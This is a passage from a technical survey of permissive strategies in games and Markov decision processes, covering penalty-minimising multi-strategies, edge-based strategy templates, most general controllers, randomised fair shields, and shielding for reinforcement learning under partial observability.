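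Randomisation can also remove the optimum. Dräger and colleagues prove this with a game that is essentially the two-state robot with the task of reaching its charger once. Suppose the multi-strategy blocks the loop with probability *ε* on each visit to *w*. For any *ε* > 0, the robot reaches the charger with probability 1, and the static penalty is *ε*. A smaller *ε* is therefore always better, as a larger *k* was before, but no value is best because *ε* = 0 would let the robot loop forever. The dynamic penalty is 1 for every *ε* > 0, because a robot that loops whenever it can makes 1/*ε* visits to *w* on average, each with an expected penalty of *ε*. All these multi-strategies therefore tie, as they did with summed penalties.

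Deterministic memoryless multi-strategies always have an optimum, because there are only finitely many of them. Finding it is NP-hard. Dräger and colleagues use *mixed integer linear programming*, a standard optimisation technique in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a specification that demands an expected reward of at least *b*, the program contains:

- a variable for each action, equal to 1 if the multi-strategy allows the action and 0 if it blocks it, with at least one allowed action per state
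- a variable for each state that stands for the expected reward the agent is sure to get from there, whichever allowed actions it takes and whatever the environment does
- inequalities that link each state's value to those of its successors, and one that requires a value of at least *b* in the initial state
- a rank for each state, to rule out endless delay

The ranks are necessary because a loop could otherwise satisfy the inequalities without earning any reward. If the robot earns a reward of 1 on reaching the charger, the loop at *w* only requires the value of *w* to be no higher than itself, which is always true. The program therefore requires that, in any state with a positive value, every allowed action without a reward has at least one possible outcome of lower rank. The loop leads only back to *w*, which cannot rank below itself, so the program has to block it.

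A solver then minimises the total weight of the blocked actions. It finds better and better multi-strategies as it runs, and each satisfies the specification, so a designer can stop it early. For randomised multi-strategies, Dräger and colleagues restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/*M* for some whole number *M*, which reduces the problem to the deterministic case on a larger game.

Tests of the method covered several existing and new models. The table compares the time needed to find a single strategy with the time needed to find the best deterministic multi-strategy, using the faster of two solvers.

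| Model and requirement | States | Lowest penalty | Single strategy | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services: deploy to preferred machines with probability at least 0.999 | 34,953 | 0.01 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
| Local power grid: a user breaks the protocol with probability at most 0.1 | 62,245 | 52 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
| The same grid, with probability at most 0.01 | 62,245 | 186 | 5.64 s | 12.27 s |
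| Investor: earn at least 90% of the highest expected profit | 21,593 | 1 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Team of agents: complete a task with probability at least 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.89 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |

Penalties from different models cannot be compared because the designers chose different weights. In the power grid model, making the requirement ten times stricter raised the lowest penalty from 52 to 186. The investor's penalty of 1 means that the investor has to buy shares immediately but can act freely afterwards. For the cloud services, the low dynamic penalty means that the multi-strategy restricts the controller only on unlikely runs.

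In another model, an Android application monitors stock prices from several data sources, and a bound on the total expected response time limits which sources it can use. Dräger and colleagues gave higher weights to the two most efficient sources at each point and obtained a multi-strategy that always offers at least two sources. If one source fails, the application can use another without exceeding the bound. Bernet and colleagues wanted permissive strategies to handle this kind of fault.

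Randomised multi-strategies did at least as well as deterministic ones in all the models tested, and sometimes much better. On a small version of the Android model, the penalty fell from 1.01 to 0.90. On a model of a sensor network, it fell from 2 to 0.38, but the solver reached its five-minute limit, so 0.38 may not be optimal.

These experiments show that penalties are practical for models with tens of thousands of states. They don't test the infinite-memory optimum for parity games, since every multi-strategy in them is memoryless and none of the requirements is to reach a goal infinitely often.

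### Weighing freedom against delay

A penalty measures only what a multi-strategy blocks, so minimising it doesn't encourage the agent to reach the goal soon. In *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, Brihaye and Goeminne (2023) give every edge both a cost for taking it and a penalty for blocking it. They ask which combinations of worst-case cost and summed penalty the agent can guarantee.

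In one of their examples, the agent can reach its goal at a cost of at most 6 with a penalty of 12, or at a cost of at most 16 with a penalty of 2. The second multi-strategy differs from the first at only one state, where it also allows a higher-cost route. Neither combination is better in both respects, so the designer has to choose. An algorithm can list all the best combinations in exponential time. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given pair of bounds is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. If the designer ranks cost above penalty or the reverse, the question is in NP.

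Suppose every move has cost 1 for the two-state robot that has to charge once. The *k*-loop strategy then has a worst-case cost of *k* + 1 and a summed penalty of 1, so *k* = 0 is the only sensible choice. With the mean penalty, which Brihaye and Goeminne do not consider in this setting, the worst-case cost would still be *k* + 1 but the penalty would be 1/(*k* + 2), so every *k* would be a reasonable compromise. The designer would still have to pick one, but could see how much delay each reduction in penalty requires.

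### Several players with their own goals

Penalties also apply when the other players have their own goals rather than simply opposing one player. *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games* (Goeminne and Monmege, 2025) studies games in which each player wants to reach a goal. The paper gives each player a multi-strategy and requires every combination of ordinary strategies chosen from these multi-strategies to be a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

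A most permissive equilibrium may not exist, for the same reason as with the two-state robot, so Goeminne and Monmege bound each player's penalty from above, with one bound for plays in which everyone keeps to the allowed moves and another for the blocks that a player needs after someone deviates. Deciding whether a permissive equilibrium exists within these bounds takes only memory polynomial in the size of the game and the largest finite bound. The same holds for *subgame perfect* equilibria, which must remain equilibria after every history, including those that begin with a deviation.

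## Fourth answer: state obligations on edges instead of blocking moves

A multi-strategy for the two-state robot must limit how long the robot may put off charging, whether the designer picks the limit by hand, by counting states or by minimising a penalty. The *strategy templates* of Anand and colleagues set no such limit. They attach conditions to the agent's edges, such as "take this edge infinitely often", and any strategy that meets the conditions wins. A template thus describes a set of winning strategies without being a strategy itself.

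### Three conditions on edges

A template consists of three collections of edges, all of which start at agent states:

- **Unsafe edges:** the agent never takes them. For each unsafe edge *e*, the template contains the formula G ¬*e*.
- **Co-live edges:** the agent takes them only finitely often. The formula is FG ¬*e*.
- **Live-groups:** a live-group is a set *H* of edges. If the play visits source states of *H* infinitely often, the agent takes edges from *H* infinitely often. The formula is GF src(*H*) → GF *H*.

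In these formulas, *e* holds whenever the token moves along *e*, *H* holds whenever it moves along some edge in *H*, and src(*H*) holds whenever it is at a state where an edge of *H* starts. FG means "from some point on, always" and GF means "infinitely often". A strategy *follows* a template if all its plays satisfy these formulas. A template is *winning* if every strategy that follows it wins from every state in the winning region.

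The edges in a live-group are interchangeable. In the graph with states *a* to *f* where the agent must visit *c* or *d* infinitely often, the template has one live-group with two edges, *a* → *c* and *a* → *d*. The agent may always use the first, always use the second, or mix them.

For the two-state robot, the template is the single live-group {*w* → *c*}. Every play visits *w* infinitely often, because *c* leads only to *w*. A play therefore satisfies the template exactly when the robot moves from *w* to *c* infinitely often, which is the objective. Every winning strategy follows this template, including the *k*-loop strategies and those whose delays grow from round to round. In the co-Büchi version, where *c* is the laboratory, a single co-live edge *w* → *c* captures every winning strategy.

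### Why the non-existence theorem does not apply

Live-groups and co-live edges restrict only what happens infinitely often. The plays that satisfy a template therefore need not form a closed set, whereas the plays that a multi-strategy allows must. For example, the live-group {*w* → *c*} allows every finite number of loops but rules out looping forever.

The drawback is that the template doesn't specify when the robot must charge. After any number of loops, one more is still compatible with it. A play can violate one of these templates in finite time only by using an unsafe edge, and in the templates that Anand and colleagues compute for a single objective, the unsafe edges are the ones that leave the winning region. A shield that blocked only these violations would therefore block the same moves as the winning-region shield of the first answer. Some other component has to decide when to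 meet each obligation. If it does this by blocking moves, it enforces a multi-strategy, and in the two-state game there is always another winning multi-strategy that allows more. The designer still has to choose something like *k*, but can do so after solving the game and change it later without solving the game again.

The objective itself describes all winning strategies in every game, but a designer can't tell from "visit *c* infinitely often" which moves lead there. A template identifies those moves, and its conditions are local enough that the agent can meet them by keeping track of its own moves. *Context-triggered Abstraction-based Control Design* (2023) uses this locality to translate the logical choices in a template into low-level feedback controllers for physical systems.

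### Computing a template

The algorithms for Büchi and co-Büchi games first compute the winning region, mark every agent edge that leaves it as unsafe, and then work inside it. For a Büchi objective, the algorithm builds layers around the goal set:

1. Let *A* be the goal set. Repeatedly add every state whose edges all lead into *A*. From these states, the play reaches the goal whatever the two players do.
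2. Find the agent states outside *A* that have an edge into *A*. The edges from these states into *A* form a new live-group.
3. Treat *A* and the states from step 2 as the new goal set, and repeat until the layers cover the whole winning region.

We can prove by contradiction that this template is winning. Suppose the innermost layer that a play visits infinitely often is not the original goal set. Either that layer's states lead inward automatically, or the live-group makes the agent take an inward edge infinitely often. In both cases the play visits a layer further in infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of the innermost layer.

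For a co-Büchi objective, call the states outside the bad set *good*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Let *A* be the set of states from which the agent can stay among good states forever. Mark every agent edge that leaves *A* as co-live.
2. Find the states outside *A* from which the agent can force the token into *A* in one move. Mark every agent edge from these states that does not lead into *A* as co-live, and add the states to *A*. Repeat until there are no more such states.
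3. If any states remain, remove *A* from the graph and start again with the rest.

Both algorithms take time O(*nm*) for a game with *n* states and *m* edges.

For parity games, Anand and colleagues extend Zielonka's recursive algorithm, which solves a game by first solving smaller games without its highest priority *p*.

*If p is even*, the algorithm sets aside the states from which the agent can force a visit to *p* and solves the rest. If the agent wins from every remaining state, it wins the whole game, and the algorithm keeps the template for the rest and adds live-groups that lead to *p*. Otherwise, the algorithm removes the states from which the environment can force the token into the environment's winning region, and starts again with what remains.

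*If p is odd*, the algorithm sets aside the states from which the environment can force a visit to *p*, then solves the rest. Let *W* be the agent's winning region there. If *W* is empty, the agent wins nowhere. Otherwise, the algorithm marks the agent's edges out of *W* as co-live, adds live-groups that lead to *W*, and continues with the states from which the agent cannot force its way into *W*.

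If the highest priority is *d*, computing a template takes time O(*n*^(*d*+O(1))). Zielonka's algorithm has the same bound, so in the worst case a template takes no longer to compute than a single strategy does with that algorithm.

The example of the robot with a charger (priority 2) and a laboratory (priority 3) shows both cases. The highest priority is odd, so the algorithm first sets the laboratory aside. In the remaining game the robot can always reach the charger, which gives the live-group {*w* → *c*}. The robot wins that game from both states, so the edge from *w* to the laboratory becomes co-live. Together, these conditions require the robot to charge infinitely often and visit the laboratory only finitely often, which is exactly the objective. The counters of Bernet and colleagues allowed at most one visit to the laboratory.

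### From a template to a strategy

A template can contain conditions that clash. If every edge out of a state is unsafe or co-live, for instance, the agent can follow the template only by eventually staying away from that state. Anand and colleagues call a template *conflict-free* if it has two properties:

- Every agent state has an outgoing edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live.
- For every live-group, each of its source states has an edge in that group that is neither unsafe nor co-live.

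The algorithms for single objectives always return conflict-free templates. A designer can extract a strategy from such a template in time O(*m*) by deleting all unsafe and co-live edges and letting the agent cycle through the remaining edges at each state. If the play visits a source state of a live-group infinitely often, the agent takes every remaining edge there infinitely often, including one from the group.

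The extracted strategy for the two-state robot alternates between looping once and charging. A designer who wants ten loops before each charge can write that strategy instead and only has to check that the robot keeps taking the edge to the charger. The extraction rule is needlessly strict about co-live edges. It never lets the robot enter the laboratory, although the template allows any finite number of visits.

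Templates also help when an edge becomes permanently unavailable. The designer adds the edge to the unsafe edges and checks whether the template is still conflict-free. If it is, the agent can switch to a new strategy immediately. Otherwise, the designer has to solve the game again without that edge. In the graph with states *a* to *f*, an agent that has been moving back and forth between *a* and *d* can go to *c* instead when the edge from *a* to *d* fails.

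When faults temporarily disable some edges, the agent can take a live-group edge if one is available, and otherwise any edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live. Anand and colleagues prove that this wins if every agent state has a reliable edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and if any faulty edge whose source the token visits infinitely often is available on infinitely many of those visits. The loop at *w* is such a reliable edge, so the two-state robot can keep working while something blocks the way to the charger, whereas the permissive strategy of Bernet and colleagues allowed only the blocked move.

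### Winning strategies that templates leave out

A template does not always capture every winning strategy. Anand and colleagues show this with a game on three states, in which the agent must visit *d* infinitely often:

- At *a*, the agent can stay, go to *b* or go to *d*.
- At *b*, the environment moves the token to *a* or *d*.
- At *d*, the agent can go to *a* or *b*.

The algorithm returns the live-group {*a* → *d*}. A condition like this is necessary because an agent that always went from *a* to *b* would lose if the environment always sent it back.

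But suppose the agent always goes from *d* to *a*, and then tries *b* first. If the environment sends it back to *a*, it goes straight to *d*. This strategy wins because every round includes a visit to *d*. But if the environment always moves from *b* to *d*, the play repeats *a*, *b*, *d* forever. It visits *a* infinitely often and never uses the edge from *a* to *d*, so the strategy does not follow the template. The live-group requires the agent to keep taking that edge itself, even if the environment keeps moving the play to *d*.

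This strategy needs memory to know whether the token came to *a* from *b* or from *d*. A memoryless strategy has the same problem if we change the game so that the environment can send the token from *b* either to *d* or to a new state *a′*, where the agent can wait or go to *d*. The live-group is now {*a* → *d*, *a′* → *d*}. The agent can win by always going from *a* to *b*, from *a′* to *d* and from *d* to *a*, but the play that repeats *a*, *b*, *d* uses neither edge in the group.

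Templates therefore don't meet Bernet and colleagues' definition of a permissive strategy, which must contain every memoryless winning strategy. Neither approach is more permissive in general, since their construction would allow the detour through *b* in this game, while the template allows any finite number of loops in the two-state game, where theirs allows none.

### Adding objectives

Templates are easy to combine. If the agent has two objectives on the same graph, the designer computes a template for each and imposes all the conditions together. If the combined template is conflict-free, every strategy that follows it meets both objectives from every state that lies in both winning regions.

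For example, suppose the two-state robot must also visit a printer infinitely often, and the graph has edges from *w* to the printer and back. The charger requirement gives the live-group {*w* → *c*}, and the printer requirement gives {*w* → printer}. These do not conflict, so the extracted strategy cycles through the loop, the charger and the printer.

A permissive strategy computed for the charger alone would rule this out. The graph has two states of priority 1, *w* and the printer, so the counter allows two visits to such states between visits to the charger. A trip to the printer requires three, because the robot passes through *w* both on the way there and on the way back. Starting from *w*, the robot could never print anything. Anand and colleagues criticise earlier permissive strategies in general for typically preserving too little behaviour for objectives that arrive later.

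*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) applies templates to pairs of robots with separate objectives. Each robot gets its own template, which requires only the cooperation needed for the two objectives and leaves the robot's other choices open.

If the combined template has conflicts, the agent must eventually stop visiting the states where they occur. The algorithm adds this requirement to every objective by giving those states the highest odd priority, then recomputes all the templates. For *k* objectives with priorities up to 2*d* + 1, the whole procedure takes time O(*kn*^(2*d*+3)).

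This procedure can miss a solution. Anand and colleagues give an example on the graph with states *a* to *f*, where *a* also has a loop. The first objective is to visit *b* only finitely often. The second is a parity objective in which *a* has priority 0, *b* has priority 2 and all other states have priority 1. An agent meets both objectives by looping at *a* forever.

But the template for the first objective marks three edges as co-live (*a* → *b*, *d* → *b* and *d* → *e*), and the template for the second puts the same edges into a live-group. The algorithm then tries to make the agent leave *a* and *d* for good, finds this impossible and reports that the agent wins nowhere, although it actually wins from every state. The error comes from the second template, which excludes looping at *a* even though looping there wins the parity game. Anand and colleagues found no such failure in their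 benchmarks.

### Most general controllers

In *A Compositional Framework for Controller Synthesis*, Baier, Klein and Klüppelholz (2011) wanted to add objectives one at a time without losing any winning strategies. A *decision function* is a rule that fixes the controller's decision after each history it can observe. A strategy in their framework generates many decision functions, and it is *most general* if it generates every one that guarantees the objective.

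They showed that finite-state controllers can implement most general strategies for safety objectives and for *co-safety* objectives, such as reachability, which a play fulfils at some finite point. Klein's thesis, *Compositional Synthesis and Most General Controllers*, extended the existence result to a larger class that includes parity objectives.

A most general controller consists of a list of all legal choices after each observable history and a fairness condition on how the controller chooses among them, as Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024) explain in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*. For the two-state robot, the legal choices at *w* could be the loop and the edge to the charger, with a fairness condition that rules out choosing the loop forever. Like a live-group, this condition excludes the limit of a sequence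 of plays without excluding the plays themselves. But the legal choices can depend on the whole observable history, so the controller can also include strategies like the detour through *b*.

To combine objectives, Klein builds a controller for the first objective, then treats the controlled system as a new system and builds a controller for the second objective on it. In the example above, a most general controller for the parity objective would keep the loop at *a*, so the second controller could still use it.

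The drawback is the extra computation, because each new controller depends on the earlier ones, whereas edge templates for different objectives all refer to the original graph. Anand and colleagues describe most general controllers as more complicated and harder to compute than their own templates. They also argue that composition restricts these controllers substantially and eliminates solutions that edge templates retain. This objection is surprising because the method is designed to retain every winning strategy, and they could not test it because no implementation was available. For single objectives, they accept that most general controllers capture all winning strategies and their own templates do not.

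### Templates for games with chance

Phalakarn and colleagues extend edge templates to stochastic games, where the agent has to win almost surely. The three kinds of condition stay the same, but the algorithms must also handle random states, where chance picks the next move. When the Büchi algorithm builds its layers, it counts a random state as leading inward if at least one of its edges does and the others stay within a region from which the agent can try again. For parity objectives, the algorithm replaces each random state with a *gadget*, a small group of ordinary states in which the two players make choices instead. It then computes a template for the resulting game, which has no random states, and discards the conditions on gadget edges.

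They also propose an extraction rule that lets the agent use co-live edges occasionally. All edges except the unsafe ones start with weight 1, and the agent picks each edge with probability proportional to its weight. Each time the agent uses an edge, the rule multiplies that edge's weight by a number *α* < 1 if the edge is co-live, and by a number *β* ≥ 1 if it belongs to a live-group.

Phalakarn and colleagues argue that, because each use of a co-live edge makes the next one less likely, the agent uses it infinitely often with probability 0. The two-state game with the laboratory is a counterexample. Let *α* = 1/2. After *j* visits to the laboratory, the robot goes there again with probability 1/(2^*j* + 1) each time it is at *w*. This probability stays the same until the robot goes, so with probability 1 it eventually does. The same is true after every visit, so the visits become rarer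 but never stop, and the robot loses with probability 1.

An easy repair is to lower the weight every time the token is at *w*, whether or not the robot uses the edge. The probabilities are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, so the robot visits the laboratory about 1.26 times on average, and only finitely many times with probability 1.

The parameter *β* is meant to speed up progress, but it can remove most of the agent's freedom. In the game with the charger, the edge from *w* to *c* has weight *β*^*j* after *j* visits to the charger, so the robot makes 1/*β*^*j* loops on average before the next visit. Over the infinite play, the robot makes *β*/(*β* − 1) loops on average, which is 2 for *β* = 2 and 11 for *β* = 1.1. With *β* = 1, it makes one loop per round on average and never stops working.

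### Templates for simultaneous moves

In a *concurrent* game, both players choose their actions at the same time. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two robots that move clockwise or anticlockwise around a small grid. The first robot wants to enter a green cell alone. In some positions, whichever direction it picks, the second robot has a move that spoils the attempt. But if the first robot picks at random, the second cannot always guess correctly, so the first eventually succeeds with probability 1.

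Because the agent needs random choices, the template's conditions apply to the probabilities of its actions:

- **Unsafe actions** always have probability 0.
- **Co-live actions:** if the play visits a state infinitely often, the probabilities that the agent gives to co-live actions there must have a finite sum.
- **Live-groups:** for each action of the opponent, the template lists the agent's actions that make progress against it. On each visit, take the total probability of each list and note the smallest total. If the play visits the group's states infinitely often, these smallest totals must have an infinite sum.

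The sums express "finitely often" and "infinitely often" in terms of probability. Suppose the two-state robot goes to the charger with probability 1/(*t* + 1) on its *t*-th step at *w* since it last charged. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, and the probability that the robot never goes is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 0. If the probability is 1/(*t* + 1)² instead, the sum is finite, and the robot loops forever with probability 1/2. The extraction rule of Phalakarn and colleagues fails because the probabilities of visiting the laboratory have an infinite sum, and the repaired rule makes this sum finite.

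Conflict-freeness and composition work as before, with actions in place of edges. To extract a memoryless strategy, the designer removes the unsafe and co-live actions and gives each remaining action a fixed positive probability. An agent can also adjust the probabilities while it runs, as long as it keeps following the template. For example, if the second robot in the grid moves clockwise most of the time, the first can learn this and favour the direction more likely to succeed.

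So far, Anand and colleagues have constructed concurrent templates for safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, but not for parity objectives in general. Only the safety templates capture every winning strategy. Their example of what a co-Büchi template can miss is a game where, in one state, the agent chooses among the actions *a*, *b*, *x* and *y* while the opponent chooses among *d*, *e* and *f*. Progress here means moving towards a region where the agent can avoid the bad state forever.

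| Opponent's action | Agent's actions that make progress |
|---|---|
| *d* | *a* or *y* |
| *e* | *b* |
| *f* | *x* |

To meet the live-group condition in this state, the agent has to keep giving enough probability to *x*, because no other action makes progress against *f*. But the agent also wins by playing *a* and *b* with probability 1/2 each and never playing *x*. This strategy makes no progress against *f*, which a co-Büchi objective does not require as long as the play stays among good states.

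## Fifth answer: let random choice deliver progress

A template lists edges that the agent must keep taking, but the agent still needs a schedule for taking them unless it chooses at random. For example, a robot that repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to charge will charge infinitely often with probability 1, even though nothing forces it to charge at any particular step.

The fifth answer generalises this with a shield that allows every action sure to keep the agent inside the almost-sure winning region, the set of states from which some policy meets the objective with probability 1. The agent has to keep trying all the allowed actions, so that it eventually reaches the goal by chance. For Büchi objectives in a finite MDP, this gives a largest set of allowed actions in every state.

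### Why it works for Büchi objectives

To compute the almost-sure winning region, let *W* be the set of all states, and call an action *safe* if all its possible results lie in *W*. Then repeat two steps until *W* stops changing:

1. Remove every state from which no path of one or more safe actions leads to a goal state.
2. Work out again which actions are safe, since the removals may have made some of them unsafe.

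Now suppose that in every state of *W* the agent takes only safe actions, and takes each of them with probability at least *ε* > 0, whatever has happened before. Let *n* be the number of states in *W*, and let *p* be the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. The agent then visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1, for the following reasons:

1. From every state in *W*, a path of at most *n* safe actions leads to a goal state. At each step, the agent picks the right action with probability at least *ε*, and that action has the right result with probability at least *p*. The agent therefore visits the goal within *n* steps with probability at least *δ* = (*εp*)ⁿ.
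2. If it misses the goal, it is still in *W*, so the same bound applies to the next *n* steps. The probability of missing the goal *m* times in a row is at most (1 − *δ*)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as *m* grows.
3. This is true from any step onwards. For each step, the probability that the agent never visits the goal again is 0, so with probability 1 there is no last visit.

The shield also never blocks an action that a winning policy could take. No policy can win from the states removed in the first round, because no path leads from them to the goal. From a state removed later, a policy either takes an unsafe action, which leads with positive probability to a state removed earlier, or takes only safe actions and never reaches the goal. Either way, it does not win almost surely. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) uses the same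 argument for agents that see only part of the state.

This does not contradict the theorem of Bernet and colleagues, which is about winning on every play. The shield for the two-state robot still allows the losing play that loops forever, but a robot that chooses by coin toss follows that play with probability 0.

### The fairness condition

The allowed actions alone don't guarantee that the robot reaches the goal, since it could still choose the loop every time. The shield therefore also requires the agent's policy to be *fair*, which means that, with probability 1, the policy takes every allowed action infinitely often in each state that it visits infinitely often. Giving each allowed action a probability of at least some fixed *ε* > 0 is one way to ensure fairness, but such a bound isn't necessary. If the agent takes an action infinitely often in some state, each possible result also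 occurs infinitely often with probability 1. So if the agent visits one state on a safe path to the goal infinitely often, it also visits the next one infinitely often, and so on up to the goal.

Fairness is stricter than necessary. The 0-loop strategy wins and uses only allowed actions, but it is not fair because it never takes the loop. In a building with a hundred rooms and one charger, a fair robot has to keep visiting all hundred rooms, whereas a live-group contains only the edges that lead towards the charger. The shield is the largest in terms of actions, since it allows every action that some winning policy takes, but the fairness condition excludes many winning policies.

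The designer still has to choose the probability *ε* with which the two-state robot goes to the charger. As with the randomised multi-strategies of Dräger and colleagues, a smaller *ε* gives more freedom, so there is no best positive value. Random choice also sets no limit on how long the robot can go without charging. With *ε* = 0.01, it makes 99 loops on average before going to the charger, but in about one round in 150 it makes 500 or more. If its battery lasts only 500 steps, the designer should add that limit to the model as a safety requirement.

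### Hostile environments

An almost-sure winning region can include states from which a hostile environment would win. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) gives the example of a state that leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to itself. The agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, but an opponent who chose the outcome each time could keep it in that state forever, as at the gate on the road to the charger.

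The designer therefore has to decide how to model the environment before computing the region. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues offer both options by turning the MDP into a game in which either an opponent or chance picks the result of each action. Both versions need only a list of each action's possible results, not the transition probabilities.

Random choice still works against an opponent if the designer computes the winning region for the game with that opponent. In the winning region of a Büchi game with *n* states, the agent has a strategy that forces a visit to the goal within *n* moves. An agent that picks each allowed move with probability at least *ε* happens to follow this strategy for *n* moves with probability at least *ε*ⁿ, whatever the opponent does. The winning-region shield of the first answer therefore guarantees recurring visits to the goal with probability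 1, as long as the agent keeps exploring at this rate. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (Horn, 2009) uses the same argument to build randomised strategies for Muller games.

### Objectives that random choice cannot meet

Random choice also works for several goals at once. Suppose the two-state robot must visit both a charger and a printer infinitely often. A deterministic strategy needs memory to determine which to visit next, but the robot can do without memory if it chooses among the loop, the charger and the printer with probability 1/3 each. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), an overview of how simple controllers can be, gives a similar example.

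This works because extra visits never turn a win into a loss. In *Trading memory for randomness*, Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004) call an objective *upward-closed* if, whenever a set of recurring states wins, every larger set wins too. They prove that in games with an opponent and chance, randomised memoryless strategies are enough to win such objectives with probability 1. Büchi objectives are upward-closed because a recurring set wins if it contains a goal state, and adding more states does not remove that goal state.

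Co-Büchi objectives are not upward-closed, and for them the fifth answer can fail completely. Let *c* be the laboratory, which the robot may visit only finitely often. The robot can win from both states, including *c*, so the shield blocks nothing. Fairness, which guaranteed success with the charger, now makes the robot enter the laboratory infinitely often and lose with probability 1.

For parity objectives, whether random choice wins depends on the graph. A fair agent in a finite MDP eventually enters a group of states that no safe action leaves, and then visits every state in the group infinitely often. So it wins with probability 1 exactly when the highest priority in every such group is even. A designer can check this before relying on random choice. The robot with a charger of priority 2 and a laboratory of priority 3 fails this test, because its only group contains the laboratory.

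If the test fails, the designer has to block some actions that a winning policy could have used a few times, which again raises the question of how many times to allow them. Random choice can still be used for part of the run. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) studies Rabin objectives, which include all parity objectives, for an agent that does not know which of several MDPs it is in. In the proof, the agent picks uniformly among the allowed actions until it reaches a part of the model where it can rule out no further MDPs. From there, it has a winning strategy that uses only a subset of the allowed actions.

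### Exploration that fades

Learning agents usually explore less as they improve, and this can break the guarantee even if every allowed action always has a positive probability. Suppose the two-state robot leaves *w* with probability 2⁻ⁿ on its *n*-th visit. The probability that it never leaves is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29.

The other 71% of robots charge at least once, but they eventually stop charging too. The expected number of trips to the charger over the whole infinite play is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so with probability 1 the robot makes only finitely many trips and fails its objective.

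Slower fading, such as leaving with probability 1/*n* on the *n*-th visit to *w*, is harmless in this example, by the same test of infinite sums that concurrent templates use. But it may not be slow enough if the route to the charger has more than one step. Suppose the robot must pass through a corridor between *w* and the charger, where it can go on or turn back. If it explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* of the run, reaching the charger takes two unlikely choices in a row, with a combined probability of less than 1/*t*². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the robot eventually stops charging. If it instead counts visits to each place separately and goes on with probability 1/*n* on the *n*-th visit, it charges infinitely often. Exploration that fades should therefore depend on the number of visits to each state rather than on the total training time.

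### Probability 1 can take a long time

Suppose the route to the charger has 20 junctions. At each one, the robot can continue or take a side passage that leads straight back to the first junction. Both moves are safe, so a shield of this kind allows both, and the robot picks each with probability 1/2.

Let *T*ₘ be the expected number of steps to pass *m* junctions. The robot must pass *m* − 1 junctions and then make one more choice, which sends it back to the start half the time. So *T*ₘ = *T*ₘ₋₁ + 1 + *T*ₘ/2, which gives *T*ₘ = 2*T*ₘ₋₁ + 2 and hence *T*ₘ = 2^(*m*+1) − 2. For 20 junctions, this is 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 steps. At one step per second, the robot needs about 24 days on average for a trip that takes 20 seconds if it always goes on.

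The delay depends heavily on the layout. If a wrong turn takes the robot back only one junction, and a wrong turn at the first junction leaves it where it is, the average falls to 20 × 21 = 420 steps. The theorem gives both robots the same guarantee. A shield that favours the edges leading towards the goal, as a template allows, can avoid most of this delay.

### Shields for agents that see only part of the state

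Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, used this principle to build shields for *partially observable* MDPs (POMDPs). In a POMDP, several states may share an observation, so the agent may not know exactly which state it is in. It has to reach a goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state. Reaching the goal once is enough, which is a weaker requirement than a Büchi objective, but the argument is the same.

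The shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of states that the agent could be in. It updates this set after every action and observation, using only the graph of the POMDP. Whether the agent can still win depends only on which states are in the set, not on their probabilities. A set may be losing even if the agent could win from each state in it, because the states may require different actions. The shield allows an action if every set that could result belongs to the winning region it is using.

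Junges and colleagues prove that any fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability 1. They require the winning region to be *productive*, which means that a path of allowed actions leads from every set in the region to the goal. This condition, as they define it, is not quite enough when the region leaves out some winning sets. Suppose a robot is waiting for a lift and cannot tell whether the lift is working. A working lift arrives with probability 1/2 each minute, and a broken one never does. The robot could also take the stairs, so it can win whether or not the lift is working.

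A region that contains the waiting robot's set and the goal, but not the stairs, meets the definition because the lift may arrive. The shield for this region allows only waiting, so if the lift is broken, the robot waits forever. The theorem does hold for the full winning region, which includes the stairs. It also holds for the regions that Junges and colleagues compute, because their algorithm looks for a path from each individual state.

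The full winning region is hard to compute, since the number of belief supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues therefore build a region outwards from the goal:

1. A solver for logical formulas looks for a simple policy that leads from some new set of states to the goal, or to sets already known to be winning.
2. The algorithm adds the new sets to the region.
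3. It repeats this until the solver finds no further policy.

The designer can stop the algorithm early and still have a correct shield, but it will block more actions. In an 8 × 8 grid with traps, the algorithm took less than a second to find a region of about 4.5 billion belief supports that covered the start. Running it to the end took 30 seconds and gave a region about 80,000 times larger. It finished on all 12 test problems within the 15-minute limit, including one with 7.7 × 10²⁵ belief supports. A method that is certain to find the full region finished on only three. When simulated agents moved at random under these shields, all of them reached the goal, "albeit after many steps".

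### What the shields did for learning agents

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines these shields with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms in six grid worlds. The table gives the number of safety violations for one of the algorithms, REINFORCE, which trained for 5,000 episodes. The figures are averages over the six worlds, and an episode can contain at most one violation.

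| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

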